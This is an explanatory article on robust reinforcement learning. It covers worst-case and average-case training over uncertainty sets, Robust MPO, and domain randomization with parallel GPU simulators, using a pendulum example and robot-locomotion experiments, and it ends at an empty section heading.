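# Training robust control policies on many simulated models: why methods assume a finite uncertainty set, and where that fails

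## Policies, simulators and uncertainty sets

Robust reinforcement learning is the study of how to train a controller that performs acceptably on a range of systems when its designer doesn't know exactly which one it will control. It draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards, and on robust control, an older branch of engineering that designs controllers to tolerate errors in the description of a machine. Many applications involve physical machines such as legged robots, robot arms and aircraft. An untrained controller can wreck this hardware, so engineers usually train it in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine would move.

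No simulator matches its machine exactly. *Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a payload whose mass distribution is unknown in advance. Sensors may also be noisy. A controller that does well in simulation can therefore do badly on the machine. This loss of performance is called the sim-to-real gap, or the "reality gap" in the survey *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024). One remedy is to train the controller on many simulated machines that differ in the properties that are uncertain. A pendulum can illustrate most of the terms needed to describe this remedy precisely.

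### A pendulum of uncertain length

Take a light rigid arm with a one-kilogram weight clamped near its tip and a motor at its pivot. The task is to hold the arm upright, weight on top. The *state* of the system consists of two numbers, the angle $\theta$ between the arm and the vertical and the speed at which that angle changes. The *action* is the torque $u$ that the motor applies. Leaving friction aside, Newton's laws give

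$$\ddot\theta = \frac{g}{\ell}\sin\theta + \frac{u}{m\ell^2},$$

where $\ell$ is the distance from pivot to weight, $m$ the mass and $g$ the acceleration of gravity. A simulator takes the present state and action, advances this equation by, say, a fiftieth of a second, and outputs the next state. With $\ell$, $m$ and $g$ fixed, the simulator is one *model*: a complete description of how the system responds to actions.

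A *policy* is the rule that maps what the controller observes to its next action. A simple example is $u = -K\theta - D\dot\theta$, which pushes against the tilt $\theta$ and damps the motion. This policy has two adjustable numbers, the gains $K$ and $D$, while a neural-network policy has thousands or millions of adjustable numbers.

After every step the simulator issues a *reward*, here 1 if the arm is within ten degrees of upright and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for the torque used. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually discounted so that a reward $t$ steps ahead is multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for some $\gamma$ slightly below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an endless episode in which the arm always stays within ten degrees of upright and uses no torque would have a return of $1/(1-0.99) = 100$. Starting positions and sensor noise vary between episodes, so we use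 the expected return of policy $\pi$ on model $M$, written $J(\pi, M)$.

Many training algorithms also maintain a *critic*, a second network that estimates the expected return if the controller takes a given action in a given state and then follows its policy. The algorithm adjusts the critic so that its estimate for the current step matches the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next step, and it shifts the policy towards actions with high estimates. The correct estimates depend on the model, because the same torque applied at the same tilt leads to different later states on a longer arm.

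Suppose that the user may clamp the weight anywhere between 0.8 and 1.2 metres from the pivot, and that the controller has no sensor for its position. The designer's best single guess, the *nominal model*, has $\ell = 1$ metre. The length appears twice in the equation, and an error in it changes the effects of torque and gravity by different amounts. At 1.2 metres, a given torque produces only 69 per cent of the angular acceleration that it produces at 1 metre, while the gravity term falls only to 83 per cent. Under the two-gain policy, the motor overcomes gravity near upright only if $K$ exceeds $mg\ell$, which is 9.8 newton-metres per radian on the nominal arm and 11.8 on the longest one. If the designer tunes the policy on the nominal model and chooses $K = 11$, the controller works on that model. On the longest arm, the same controller lets the weight tip away from upright until it settles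 at a lean of about 36 degrees, where the torque balances gravity.

### Average return and worst-case return

The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of all models on which the designer requires the policy to perform well. For the pendulum, it might contain one model for every length from 0.8 to 1.2 metres. A policy has a different return on each model, so the designer has to decide how to combine these returns into one number that training can increase.

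One choice is the average. The designer picks a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over models and looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{M \sim \mathcal{D}}\,[\,J(\pi, M)\,].$$

This is the objective of *domain randomization*, which draws a fresh model from the distribution for each training episode. The other choice is the worst case:

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{M \in \mathcal{U}} \; J(\pi, M).$$

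Here a policy's score is its *worst-case return*, the lowest expected return it has on any model in the set. In *Solving robust MDPs as a sequence of static RL problems*, Zouitine, Geist and Rachelson (2024) write that whether to use this score depends on how critical the application is. They add that domain randomization has succeeded in practice but does not optimize worst-case performance.

The two objectives can rank policies differently, as the invented returns below illustrate. The gentle policy uses little torque but fails to hold the longest arm. The stiff policy holds all three arms, but the torque it uses lowers its return on each.

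| Policy | 0.8 m | 1.0 m | 1.2 m | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | 90 | 95 | 40 | 75 | 40 |
| Stiff | 70 | 72 | 65 | 69 | 65 |

When the three lengths have equal weight, the gentle policy has the higher average and the stiff policy has the higher minimum. If the two shorter lengths are equally likely, the stiff policy has the higher average only when the longest arm's probability is above roughly 46 per cent. The weights don't affect the minimum, but the choice of models does. Without the 1.2-metre arm, the gentle policy has the higher average and also the higher minimum, 90 against 70. A designer who optimizes the average therefore has to get the probabilities about right, while one who optimizes the worst case has to judge correctly which models belong in the set, including models that hardly ever occur.

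In exchange, the second designer gets a guarantee that if the real system is in the set, the policy's expected return on it is at least the worst-case return over the set. When the designer builds the set from data, this guarantee becomes probabilistic. Grand-Clément (2026) observes in the lecture notes *Robust Markov Decision Processes* that a policy chosen this way achieves its guaranteed return with at least the probability that the set contains the true model.

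### Robust Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical setting is the *Markov decision process*, or MDP. It consists of states, actions, rewards, a discount factor, a starting distribution, and transition probabilities. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Each pendulum simulator is an MDP in which each action in each state leads to a single next state with probability 1.

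In a *robust MDP*, an uncertainty set $\mathcal{P}$ of transition probabilities replaces the single $P$, and the goal is to find the policy that solves $\max_\pi \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} J(\pi, P)$. A typical set, in Grand-Clément's presentation, contains every $P$ whose entries are all within some $\epsilon$ of the frequencies observed in data. One can read the problem as a game in which the designer commits to a policy, then an adversary, often called "nature", picks the member of the set on which that policy does worst.

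Uncertainty sets differ in their shape. A *finite list* contains finitely many named models, such as the three pendulums in the table. A *continuous* set contains a whole range, such as every length between 0.8 and 1.2 metres. (Both words describe the number of models. The number of states is a separate matter, and a pendulum has infinitely many states even when its length is known exactly.)

A set is *rectangular* if the adversary can choose the worst behaviour independently for each state and action. The pendulum's set is not rectangular, because one length governs the motion at every angle. A rectangular set would let the arm be long when it leans left and short when it leans right, but a real arm's length doesn't change. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, calls rectangularity "a sort of independence assumption" and concedes that it is not always appropriate. Rectangularity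 also makes policies cautious, because they must guard against combinations that cannot occur.

The real model may also change over time. Under *fixed-model* uncertainty, it is unknown but stays the same throughout an episode, as when the user clamps the weight before switching on the motor. Under *switching-model* uncertainty, it may change at every time step, as it would if the clamp were loose and the weight slid along the arm. Zouitine and colleagues argue that practical problems are mostly of the fixed kind, although most robust training algorithms assume the switching kind. The distinction affects, among other things, whether a policy benefits from memory of past observations.

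### From robust control to deep reinforcement learning

Control engineers worked on this problem long before neural networks were trained for it. In robust control, as Brunke and colleagues describe it, the designer splits the dynamics into a nominal part and an unknown part with a known bound, then looks for one controller that keeps the system stable for every unknown part within the bound. This controller stays fixed, whereas adaptive control adjusts the controller's parameters while the system runs. Robust control gives strong guarantees, but its methods apply largely to linear systems, where the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and action plus a disturbance. The pendulum is close to linear near upright, but a walking robot fits the linear model much less well because its feet strike and leave the ground.

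A second line of work began in operations research, out of concern about errors in estimated transition probabilities. Analysts who solved MDPs for planning problems estimated these probabilities from historical records, then computed the best policy as if the estimates were exact. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005), in *Robust Control of Markov Decision Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*, start from the observation that optimal policies can be very sensitive to the transition probabilities, which are often far from accurate. Grand-Clément traces the idea of replacing the estimate with a set to a 1973 paper by Satia and Lave. But Iyengar objected that the earlier work gave no way to construct the set and that its robust problem took at least ten times as much computation to solve as the ordinary one.

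Iyengar (2005) and Nilim and El Ghaoui, working independently, dealt with both complaints. They built the sets from statistical confidence regions, so that the data determine how large a set should be, and they showed that the computation need be only modestly harder than for an ordinary MDP. Rectangularity made this possible. When the adversary can choose separately at each state and action, the one large minimum over whole models breaks up into many small ones, and the best worst-case value $V(s)$ of each state satisfies a robust version of the Bellman equation, the recursion at the heart of dynamic programming:

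$$V(s) = \max_a \; \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \; \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\,[\,r(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\,].$$

Here $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ is the set of possible next-state distributions for one state and one action. An algorithm can start from any guess for $V$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values converge. The equation does not require $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ to be finite. According to Grand-Clément, the sets for which the two 2005 papers gave algorithms include finite lists of distributions and several kinds of ball around an estimated distribution. Each of these lists covers only one state and action, whereas each entry in a list of pendulums is a whole model. The adversary can therefore choose an entry from each list independently and form whole models that nobody specified.

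The distinction between fixed and switching models dates from the same two papers. According to the survey *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024), which shares its main title with Grand-Clément's notes, Iyengar called them "static" and "dynamic", while Nilim and El Ghaoui called them "time-stationary" and "time-varying".

Deep reinforcement learning kept the worst-case objective but represents policies and critics as neural networks, so it lacks the table of states that had made the objective manageable. Zouitine and colleagues trace one branch of this work from Morimoto and Doya, who in 2005 cast robust learning as a two-player game, to Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning, which Pinto and colleagues introduced in 2017. In that method, a *learned adversary*, a second policy with the opposite goal, applies forces to the simulated robot during training, such as a force on the foot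 of a one-legged hopper. Other methods in this branch let the adversary alter the model itself. Domain randomization, which Tobin and colleagues also introduced in 2017, instead optimizes average performance across the simulated models.

Training a policy to increase its average return across models is much easier than training it to increase its minimum return. For the average, an algorithm can draw a model at random and run the policy on it, and the resulting return is an unbiased estimate of the average. For the minimum, a randomly drawn model is seldom the worst one, and the worst model can change whenever the policy does, so the algorithm has to compute or approximate the minimum repeatedly during training. With three pendulums, that means comparing three numbers. For general sets, even convex ones, Grand-Clément proves that computing the minimum can be NP-hard for a single fixed policy,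 so no efficient algorithm is known. Whether training against the worst model is feasible therefore depends on the form of the uncertainty set.

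## Training against the worst model in a finite list

When the uncertainty set is a finite list, an algorithm can look for the worst model every time it trains its critic. Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues at DeepMind did this in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019, presented at ICLR 2020). They changed how an existing algorithm, Maximum a-posteriori Policy Optimization (MPO), trains its critic, and called the result Robust MPO. Derman, Mann and colleagues had already trained worst-case critics on lists of five or ten models in *Soft-Robust Actor-Critic Policy-Gradient* (2018), and they credit Di-Castro Shashua and Mannor with a version from 2017. Robust MPO is still the clearest example, because it changes a single term of the base algorithm and Mankowitz and colleagues tested it on ten tasks.

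### One update of Robust MPO

*Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation* (Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues, 2018) introduced MPO, which alternates between training the critic and improving the policy. Both steps use transitions from past episodes, which are stored in a replay buffer. Robust MPO changes only the critic step.

Suppose the list consists of the pendulums of 0.8, 1.0 and 1.2 metres, with the 1-metre arm as the nominal model. The controller acts only in the nominal simulator. In state $s$ it applies torque $a$ and collects reward $r$, and the algorithm records all three. Ordinary MPO would train on the next state that followed. Robust MPO works out where the same state and torque would have led on each listed arm: it sets each simulator to state $s$, applies $a$ for one time step, and so obtains three next states $s'_1$, $s'_2$ and $s'_3$. The policy picks an action $a'_k$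 in each of them, and the critic estimates the return from there. (Strictly, these estimates come from a copy of the critic that the algorithm refreshes only now and then, which keeps the target from moving with every adjustment.) The lowest estimate goes into the target:

$$y = r + \gamma \, \min_{k} \, Q(s'_k, a'_k).$$

The algorithm then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared error $(y - Q(s,a))^2$.

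The three arms' motions barely differ over a fiftieth of a second, so the estimates should be close. Suppose the reward is 0.95, the discount factor is 0.99, and the estimates are 70.2 for the short arm, 70.0 for the nominal one and 69.7 for the long one. The ordinary target would be $0.95 + 0.99 \times 70.0 = 70.25$, and the worst-case target would be $0.95 + 0.99 \times 69.7 = 69.95$.

Even a difference of 0.3 accumulates, because the critic's estimate at one state feeds into the target for the state before it. If the worst next state were worth 0.3 less than the nominal one at every step, the two critics would be $0.99 \times 0.3 / (1 - 0.99) = 29.7$ points apart. By taking the minimum at each step, the critic accumulates the long arm's disadvantage over a whole episode, though the algorithm never runs a whole episode on the long arm.

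To improve the policy, MPO samples several actions in each recorded state (15 in these experiments), weights each in proportion to $\exp(Q/\eta)$, where $\eta$ is a temperature, and trains the policy network to imitate the weighted sample. Robust MPO does the same, but takes the weights from a worst-case critic. For example, a firmer push in the same pendulum state might have a reward of 0.94 and estimates of 69.9, 69.9 and 69.8. An ordinary critic would value it below the first push (70.14 against 70.25), but the worst-case critic would value it above (70.04 against 69.95), so the policy would shift towards the firmer push.

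### The soft-robust variant

Derman and colleagues objected that policies trained for the worst case can be too cautious. They gave the example of someone who chooses between founding a start-up and teaching at a school: a planner who considers only the worst outcome will always teach. Their remedy was to fix a probability distribution over the listed models and to average over them. Mankowitz and colleagues adopted this as a second variant of their algorithm, with equal weights on the $K$ models:

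$$y_{\text{soft}} = r + \gamma \, \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q(s'_k, a'_k).$$

This gives 70.22 for the first push and 70.11 for the firmer one, so the soft-robust critic, like the ordinary critic, assigns the first push a higher value. The firmer push would score higher only if the long arm did considerably worse or had more weight.

In earlier experiments with a cart that balances a pole, Derman and colleagues drew five pole lengths at random around a nominal 0.3. The worst-case policy kept a steady reward as the length varied, but the soft-robust policy did better near the nominal length. For a pendulum, they drew ten masses around a nominal 2. The worst-case policy was less sensitive to the mass than an ordinary policy, but it never solved the task particularly well.

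### Where the list has to be finite

The formula for Robust MPO allows an infinite uncertainty set. Mankowitz and colleagues write the target with an infimum, the generalization of a minimum to infinite sets, over whatever set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of next-state distributions the designer supplies. Their program needs a finite set because it evaluates the infimum by enumeration, computing one next state and one critic estimate per model and keeping the lowest estimate. It could not finish if the set contained a model for every length between 0.8 and 1.2 metres.

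The computation also grows in proportion to the number of models in the list. With three models, a batch of 1,024 recorded transitions, the size used in these experiments, needs estimates at 3,072 next states. The next states can be computed once and stored, but the estimates must be recomputed as the critic learns. Mankowitz and colleagues report that larger lists gave similar results and that they used three models to save computation.

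Without the extra simulators, the algorithm would have only the next state it observed, which comes from the nominal model. *Provably Efficient Q-learning for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that this state generally gives a biased estimate of the worst-case target, so an algorithm needs some other source of information about the unfavourable models. In Robust MPO, this source is the list. Methods for a ball of distributions around the observed one can instead compute the target from nominal data. One example is RFQI, an algorithm included in the software library and benchmark *RobustRLlib* (2026).

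Taking the minimum over next states is correct only because each one belongs to a model that the designer has allowed. *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty* (2026) instead considers a ball of distributions within a limited distance of the nominal one. The minimum is too pessimistic there because it puts all the probability on the single worst sample, and that distribution lies outside the ball. The correct computation is a soft minimum, a weighted average that gives more weight to low values.

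In *Max-Min Off-Policy Actor-Critic Method Focusing on Worst-Case Robustness to Model Misspecification*, Tanabe, Sato and colleagues (2022) identify an advantage and a drawback of Robust MPO. It doesn't need a simulator that is valid over the entire range of parameters, and such a simulator can be tedious to build. However, if the uncertainty is continuous, the designer must first sample a finite number of models from the range, and the choice of sample affects the worst-case performance.

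### What the contraction theorem guarantees

The critic's target depends on the critic's own estimates, so it isn't obvious that repeated updates settle down. The theory behind Robust MPO addresses this for an idealized critic, one that stores an exact value for every state. Let $T$ be the operation that replaces each value $V(s)$ by its worst-case target under a fixed policy. For any two sets of values $U$ and $V$,

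$$\| T U - T V \| \le \gamma \, \| U - V \|,$$

where the double bars denote the largest difference at any state. Iyengar had proved this for the ordinary robust problem. Mankowitz and colleagues extended it to a version with an entropy term, which penalizes the policy for moving far from its predecessor, and most of their experiments use that version.

The proof uses a model that is worst, or arbitrarily close to worst, when the next states have values $V$. Under the values $U$, the minimum can't exceed what this model gives. The two minima therefore differ by no more than the average difference between $U$ and $V$ under this model, and multiplying by $\gamma$ gives the bound. An infinite set may have no worst model, but one arbitrarily close to worst is enough, so the theorem holds for both finite and infinite sets.

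Each round therefore multiplies any difference by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, 459 rounds reduce it to less than a hundredth of its original size, and the values approach the same fixed point whatever the starting guess. That fixed point is the worst-case value over the set when an adversary may pick a different model from the list at every step. If each round also chooses the best action, the values still converge in the same way, and the fixed point is the best achievable worst-case value.

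A neural-network critic does not store exact values, and for this case the paper gives an error bound. If each round misses its target by at most $\epsilon$, then after $N$ rounds the value of the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most

$$\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma} \left( \frac{\epsilon}{1-\gamma} + \gamma^{N} D \right),$$

where $D$ is the largest gap at any state between the starting guess and the optimal value. The part that contains $D$ vanishes as $N$ grows. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the remaining part is 19,800 times $\epsilon$, so an error of only 0.01 per round allows a shortfall of 198, on a pendulum task where no policy can score above 100. The theorem shows that the worst-case target is a coherent thing to aim at. Whether a trained network gets close to it is a matter for experiment.

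### Ten simulated tasks

Mankowitz and colleagues ran Robust MPO on nine tasks from the DeepMind control suite, a set of standard problems in the MuJoCo physics simulator, and on a simulated robot hand that turns a cube to a given orientation. In each task they varied one physical property, choosing three values by hand for the training list and three others for testing.

| Task | Property varied | Listed models | Test models |
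|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | First link length, m | 1.0, 1.025, 1.05 | 1.15, 1.2, 1.25 |
| Cart-pole, balance | Pole length, m | 0.5, 1.9, 2.1 | 2.0, 2.2, 2.3 |
| Cart-pole, swing-up | Pole length, m | 1.0, 1.4, 1.7 | 1.2, 1.5, 1.8 |
| Cheetah, run | Torso length, m | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.325, 0.35 |
| Hopper, hop | Calf length, m | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.45, 0.5 |
| Hopper, stand | Calf length, m | 0.32, 0.33, 0.34 | 0.4, 0.475, 0.5 |
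| Pendulum, swing-up | Ball mass, kg | 1.0, 1.1, 1.4 | 1.5, 1.6, 1.7 |
| Walker, run and walk | Thigh length, m | 0.225, 0.2375, 0.25 | 0.35, 0.375, 0.4 |
| Robot hand | Half the cube's width, m | 0.025, 0.022, 0.020 | 0.021, 0.018, 0.015 |

They trained each policy on the nine suite tasks for 30,000 episodes. The hand was a harder problem, with 79 numbers in its state and 20 in its action, and they trained on it for 6,000 episodes of about ten seconds each. They repeated every experiment five times. The baseline was the same algorithm with the ordinary target.

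The worst-case policy earned a higher average reward than the baseline on the test models of all nine suite tasks. The soft-robust policy beat the baseline on every task except the cheetah, but it did not outperform the worst-case policy. On the hand task, the worst-case policy also beat the baseline, especially with the smaller cubes. In the walking task, the worst-case policy learned to drag one leg, while the baseline learned a regular gait.

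The paper also includes a finer test on two tasks, starting at the nominal model and moving away from it. The balancing task used pole lengths from 0.5 to 1.9 metres in steps of 0.2, and the other task used six pendulums. The worst-case policy held its performance better than the baseline as the models moved further from the nominal one. The soft-robust policy did better than the worst-case policy at small changes and worse at larger ones. Both were competitive with the baseline on the nominal model, so there was little sign on these two tasks of the excessive caution that had worried Derman and colleagues.

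The worst-case policy's advantage came partly from the choice of nominal model. Mankowitz and colleagues always used the least perturbed model on the list, to bring out the effect of large changes. On the balancing task, the baseline trained on a 0.5-metre pole and was tested on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres, while the worst-case critic had used next states from poles of 1.9 and 2.1 metres during training. When they made the middle or the longest pole the nominal model, all three policies performed comparably. On the pendulum task, the worst-case policy kept a clear lead even with the middle model as the nominal model, since that model was still far from the test models.

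### More data and domain randomization

The worst-case critic trains on three next states for every one the baseline uses, so its advantage might come only from having more data. To check this, Mankowitz and colleagues trained the baseline for three times as many episodes on cart-pole balancing and pendulum swing-up. Its performance on the test models did not improve and sometimes fell. They attribute this to overfitting to the nominal model.

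The extra episodes all came from one simulator, though, and variety might matter more than quantity, so the next comparison was with domain randomization. When domain randomization used the same three models as the worst-case critic, the worst-case policy did significantly better on both tasks. On the pendulum task, the only one tested with 100 models, domain randomization improved but still did not outperform the worst-case policy trained with three.

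In the pendulum example, the three possible targets for the first push are 70.45, 70.25 and 69.95. Domain randomization trains the critic on squared errors from all the models, and the estimate that minimizes their average is the average target, 70.22. A bad result on the long arm has a weight of one third, and a good result on the short arm can offset it. With the worst-case target, the estimate moves to 69.95. This target rises only when performance improves on whichever model is currently worst, which may be the long arm at one tilt and the short arm at another.

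Mankowitz and colleagues draw the same kind of distinction between domain randomization and their soft-robust variant. They argue that averaging the errors of several models and averaging their targets lead to different updates of the critic. For a given state, action and reward this is not so, as a line of algebra shows:

$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_k (y_k - Q)^2 = (\bar{y} - Q)^2 + \frac{1}{K}\sum_k (y_k - \bar{y})^2,$$

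where $y_k$ is the target from model $k$ and $\bar{y}$ is the average target. The last term does not depend on $Q$, so the two errors have identical gradients. The methods must differ in their data instead. With domain randomization the controller acts in every simulator, and a state reached mostly on long arms gets an estimate that mostly reflects long arms. The soft-robust controller acts only in the nominal simulator, and its critic gives the three models equal weight in every state it records.

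The comparison with 100 models is more impressive, but it covers one task with one uncertain property, and it tests both policies at the far end of the range, where an average-case method would be expected to do worst. Later evidence is mixed. Tanabe and colleagues compared domain randomization with their own worst-case method, which searches a continuous range for bad models, on 19 MuJoCo tasks. They estimated worst-case return from a grid of 10, 100 or 1,000 models, depending on whether one, two or three properties varied. Their method had the higher worst-case return on 13 tasks and domain randomization on 6. Several of the differences were smaller than the statistical uncertainty, but on one of the cheetah tasks domain randomization led by 6,760 to 5,270. Tanabe and colleagues suggest that optimizing a minimum is generally less stable than optimizing an average, which would explain how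 a worst-case method can have the lower worst-case return.

### What the tests leave out

The guarantee of worst-case training applies to the models on the list, but the main experiments mostly test other models. Of the 27 test values in the nine suite tasks, 24 lie outside the range of the listed values. The walker, for example, trained with thighs of at most 0.25 metres and was tested with thighs of 0.35 metres or more. Success this far outside the range shows that these policies can generalize, but the contraction theorem doesn't predict it. The cheetah's results also can't be explained simply by training on changes in the same direction as the tests, because its list extends to longer torsos, while all its test torsos are shorter than the nominal one.

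Gaps inside the range received less attention. Apart from the finer test on two tasks, only three test values in the suite lie between listed ones, two of them in the cart-pole swing-up task. If a policy does well at the listed lengths of 1.4 and 1.7 metres and at the test length of 1.5, that does not show how it performs at every length in between.

The experimenters chose the models using their own judgement. Mankowitz and colleagues defend this as common practice, since engineers often know their machines well, and their own trials with altered lists and with models learned from data show how much the results depend on the choice. But each list varied only one property, whereas a real robot may differ from its simulator in mass, friction and delay at once. All ten tasks also ran in simulation, so the "real" system was always another setting of the same simulator. A follow-up, *Robust Constrained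 Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020), extends the problem to controllers that must also respect constraints when the dynamics change, but its "real" system was also another setting of the simulator.

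## Training across thousands of randomized simulators in parallel

Robust MPO needs more computation for each model added to its list. Domain randomization avoids this extra computation because it averages over simulated robots without comparing them. Engineers now run thousands of simulators in parallel on a graphics processor (GPU), which performs the same calculation on many sets of numbers at once.

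### One round of training

Suppose a GPU holds 8,192 copies of the pendulum. For each copy, the program draws a length between 0.8 and 1.2 metres, and perhaps also a mass, a pivot friction, a motor strength and a delay between command and torque. One policy network controls all the copies. It receives their observations as a single table and returns a torque for each copy, but it isn't given the lengths or any other drawn values. The simulator advances each copy by one time step under that copy's physics and computes its reward. A copy restarts if its arm has fallen or its episode has reached the time limit.

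After a few dozen steps, the training algorithm compares the rewards with the critic's estimates. Where an action turned out better than the critic had estimated, the algorithm makes that action more likely in similar states. Each copy's data give a gradient, the direction in which the policy's adjustable numbers should move to raise the return on that copy. The algorithm averages the gradients of all $N$ copies,

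$$g = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \nabla J(\pi, M_i),$$

moves the policy a small distance in the direction $g$, and begins the next round.

The gradient mostly pushes the gain $K$ up on long arms, and pushes it down on short arms to save torque. Training settles where these effects cancel. The worst arm gets no extra weight. Its effect on the average gradient depends on how steeply its return changes with the policy, so an arm that does badly and whose return hardly changes contributes almost nothing.

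### Eleven minutes for a walking robot

Naik, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics*, trained a walking policy for the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot with 12 motorized joints. The policy receives 45 numbers, including the joint angles and speeds, the direction of gravity and a joystick command, and outputs a target angle for each joint. They used Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in one update. Training with 8,192 simulated robots for a total of 250 million steps took about 11 minutes on one consumer GPU, an RTX 4070 Ti, including three minutes to compile the code.

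They trained two policies on simulated robots with varying masses, part lengths and centres of mass. For one policy, they also varied the coefficient of friction between foot and floor from 0.6 to 1.0, while the baseline policy always trained with 1.0. Both policies then ran on the real robot without further training. On a wet vinyl sheet, the robot fell in three of ten trials with the baseline and in none of ten with the friction-randomized policy. On carpet, the two were hard to tell apart. Ten trials per policy is a small sample. If both policies were equally prone to falling, all three falls would still occur with the baseline about one time in ten.

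In a harder test, the robot had to walk across the side of a slope in an indoor facility that imitates the Moon's surface. A policy trained with no randomization fell in nine of ten trials. The friction-randomized policy, which had not been trained on slopes, fell in some trials and succeeded in others. Another policy had been trained on slopes of 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 degrees, introduced in stages. It either crossed or stopped partway and stood still, possibly because standing still had avoided the penalty for falling in simulation. This policy had also been trained for 350 million steps, so its advantage may not come from the slopes alone.

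Humanoids take a similar time to train. Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, trained the Unitree G1 and Booster T1 to walk on rough ground, using thousands of simulated copies on one RTX 4090. They randomized mass, friction, the delay before an action takes effect, the gains of the joint controllers and, for the G1, the centre of mass. They also pushed the simulated robots every few seconds. They used algorithms that store past transitions and train on them repeatedly, which learned faster than PPO in the same setting. To train policies that imitate recorded human motion, they used 16,384 copies on four GPUs, and the real G1 completed a dance of more than two minutes.

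### Models drawn once and models redrawn

A program can draw its 8,192 pendulum lengths once, when training starts, and keep them. Copy 17, for example, might have a length of 1.07 metres in every episode. The training set is then a finite list, although nobody chose its entries by hand, and training maximizes the policy's average return over that list. The program can instead draw a new length whenever a copy starts a new episode, or at every policy update. Training then samples from the continuous distribution rather than a fixed list.

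In the Go2 experiment, drawing once gives 8,192 robots, while redrawing at every episode gives at least thirty times as many. Episodes lasted at most 1,000 steps, so 250 million steps make up roughly 250,000 episodes or more. Naik and colleagues write that each episode began with a freshly sampled configuration. Many descriptions are less explicit, and "randomized across environments" could describe either design.

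Most documentation for current simulators recommends sampling physical properties once. The table compares the relevant pages for Isaac Lab, Genesis World (*Domain randomization*) and mjlab (*Events*).

| Simulator | Recommended for start-up | Typical changes at each reset |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Lab | Surface friction, masses, joint properties | Position, velocity and joint angles |
| Genesis World | Friction, masses, centres of mass, joint-controller gains | Velocity commands and starting poses |
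| mjlab | Masses and motor inertia | Starting state, plus any property the designer wants to redraw |

The uncertainty set is finite partly for practical reasons. Isaac Lab passes new masses and friction values through the CPU, which slows down a simulation that otherwise stays on the GPU. Its physics engine also crashes if a scene contains more than 64,000 distinct surface materials. Isaac Lab therefore samples a set of materials once, and later calls can only reassign materials from that set to different surfaces. Even if a designer reassigns friction at every reset, it can take only finitely many values.

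Genesis World gives a different reason, which is that friction and mass describe the body rather than the episode. It warns that resetting them at every step wastes time and can destabilize the physics calculation. mjlab also has an "interval" setting for changes during an episode, which its documentation suggests using for random pushes and drifting model parameters. Drifting parameters are a case of switching-model uncertainty, whereas values drawn at start-up or reset fall under fixed-model uncertainty.

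When only one property varies, a fixed list of thousands of copies can be almost as good as a continuous range. The 8,192 pendulum lengths would lie about 0.05 millimetres apart on average. But 8,192 is $2^{13}$, so with 13 uncertain properties there is on average only one copy for each combination of "above the midpoint" and "below the midpoint". This sparse coverage matters less for the average return than for the minimum, because the error in a sampled average for a given policy depends on the spread of returns and the number of copies, regardless of how many properties vary.

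### Whether the copies compute the right physics

The simulator's accuracy limits how useful a list of 8,192 models can be. *GPUSimBench* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared seven GPU simulators with a real collision. A steel ball rolled down a 20-degree ramp into a stack of 27 two-centimetre wooden cubes, and the experimenters recorded where the cubes lay after five seconds. They ran 16 real trials and 16 simulated copies, which used the measured sizes, masses and friction coefficients. The score was the average distance the simulated cubes would have to move to reach the real positions, under the matching that minimizes this distance.

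The closest simulator, ManiSkill, was off by 2.5 centimetres, more than the width of a cube. MuJoCo Playground, which Naik and colleagues adapted for the Go2, was off by 3.4 centimetres, Genesis by 4.8 and Isaac Lab by 5.4. Madrona was off by more than two metres because its cubes kept sliding across the wooden surface.

The experimenters fixed all random seeds and gave every copy the same starting conditions. Even so, copies within a single Isaac Lab run ended an average of 4.2 centimetres apart, though repeating the whole run gave the same overall result. In MuJoCo Playground, copies within a run agreed, but separate runs differed by 1.4 centimetres. Madrona and MuJoCo Warp showed both kinds of variation, and Genesis and MJX showed neither. Zhang and colleagues attribute the variation to rounding. A GPU may add the same numbers in a different order each time, and collisions amplify the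 tiny differences that result.

This variation makes the ranking harder to interpret. Real trials also vary, so a simulator whose 16 copies all end identically cannot match the real distribution exactly, even if its physics is right on average. Some of ManiSkill's good score may come from numerical scatter that happens to resemble the real scatter. The benchmark also covers only one contact task, on one GPU with one set of software versions.

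Errors shared by every simulator copy are a more serious problem for domain randomization than errors that vary between copies. If every copy makes the same error in modeling contact, sampling 8,192 different masses does not correct it. Zhang and colleagues therefore advise randomizing around a simulator that already matches the real system well, and warn against using randomization to make up for a systematic bias.

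Contact also limits the number of copies. On the benchmark's 12-gigabyte GPU, Genesis could simulate 131,072 robot arms at once, at a combined rate of about 11 million steps per second. With stacks of falling cubes, it could simulate only 2,048 copies, at about 22,000 steps per second.

### Linear-quadratic theory

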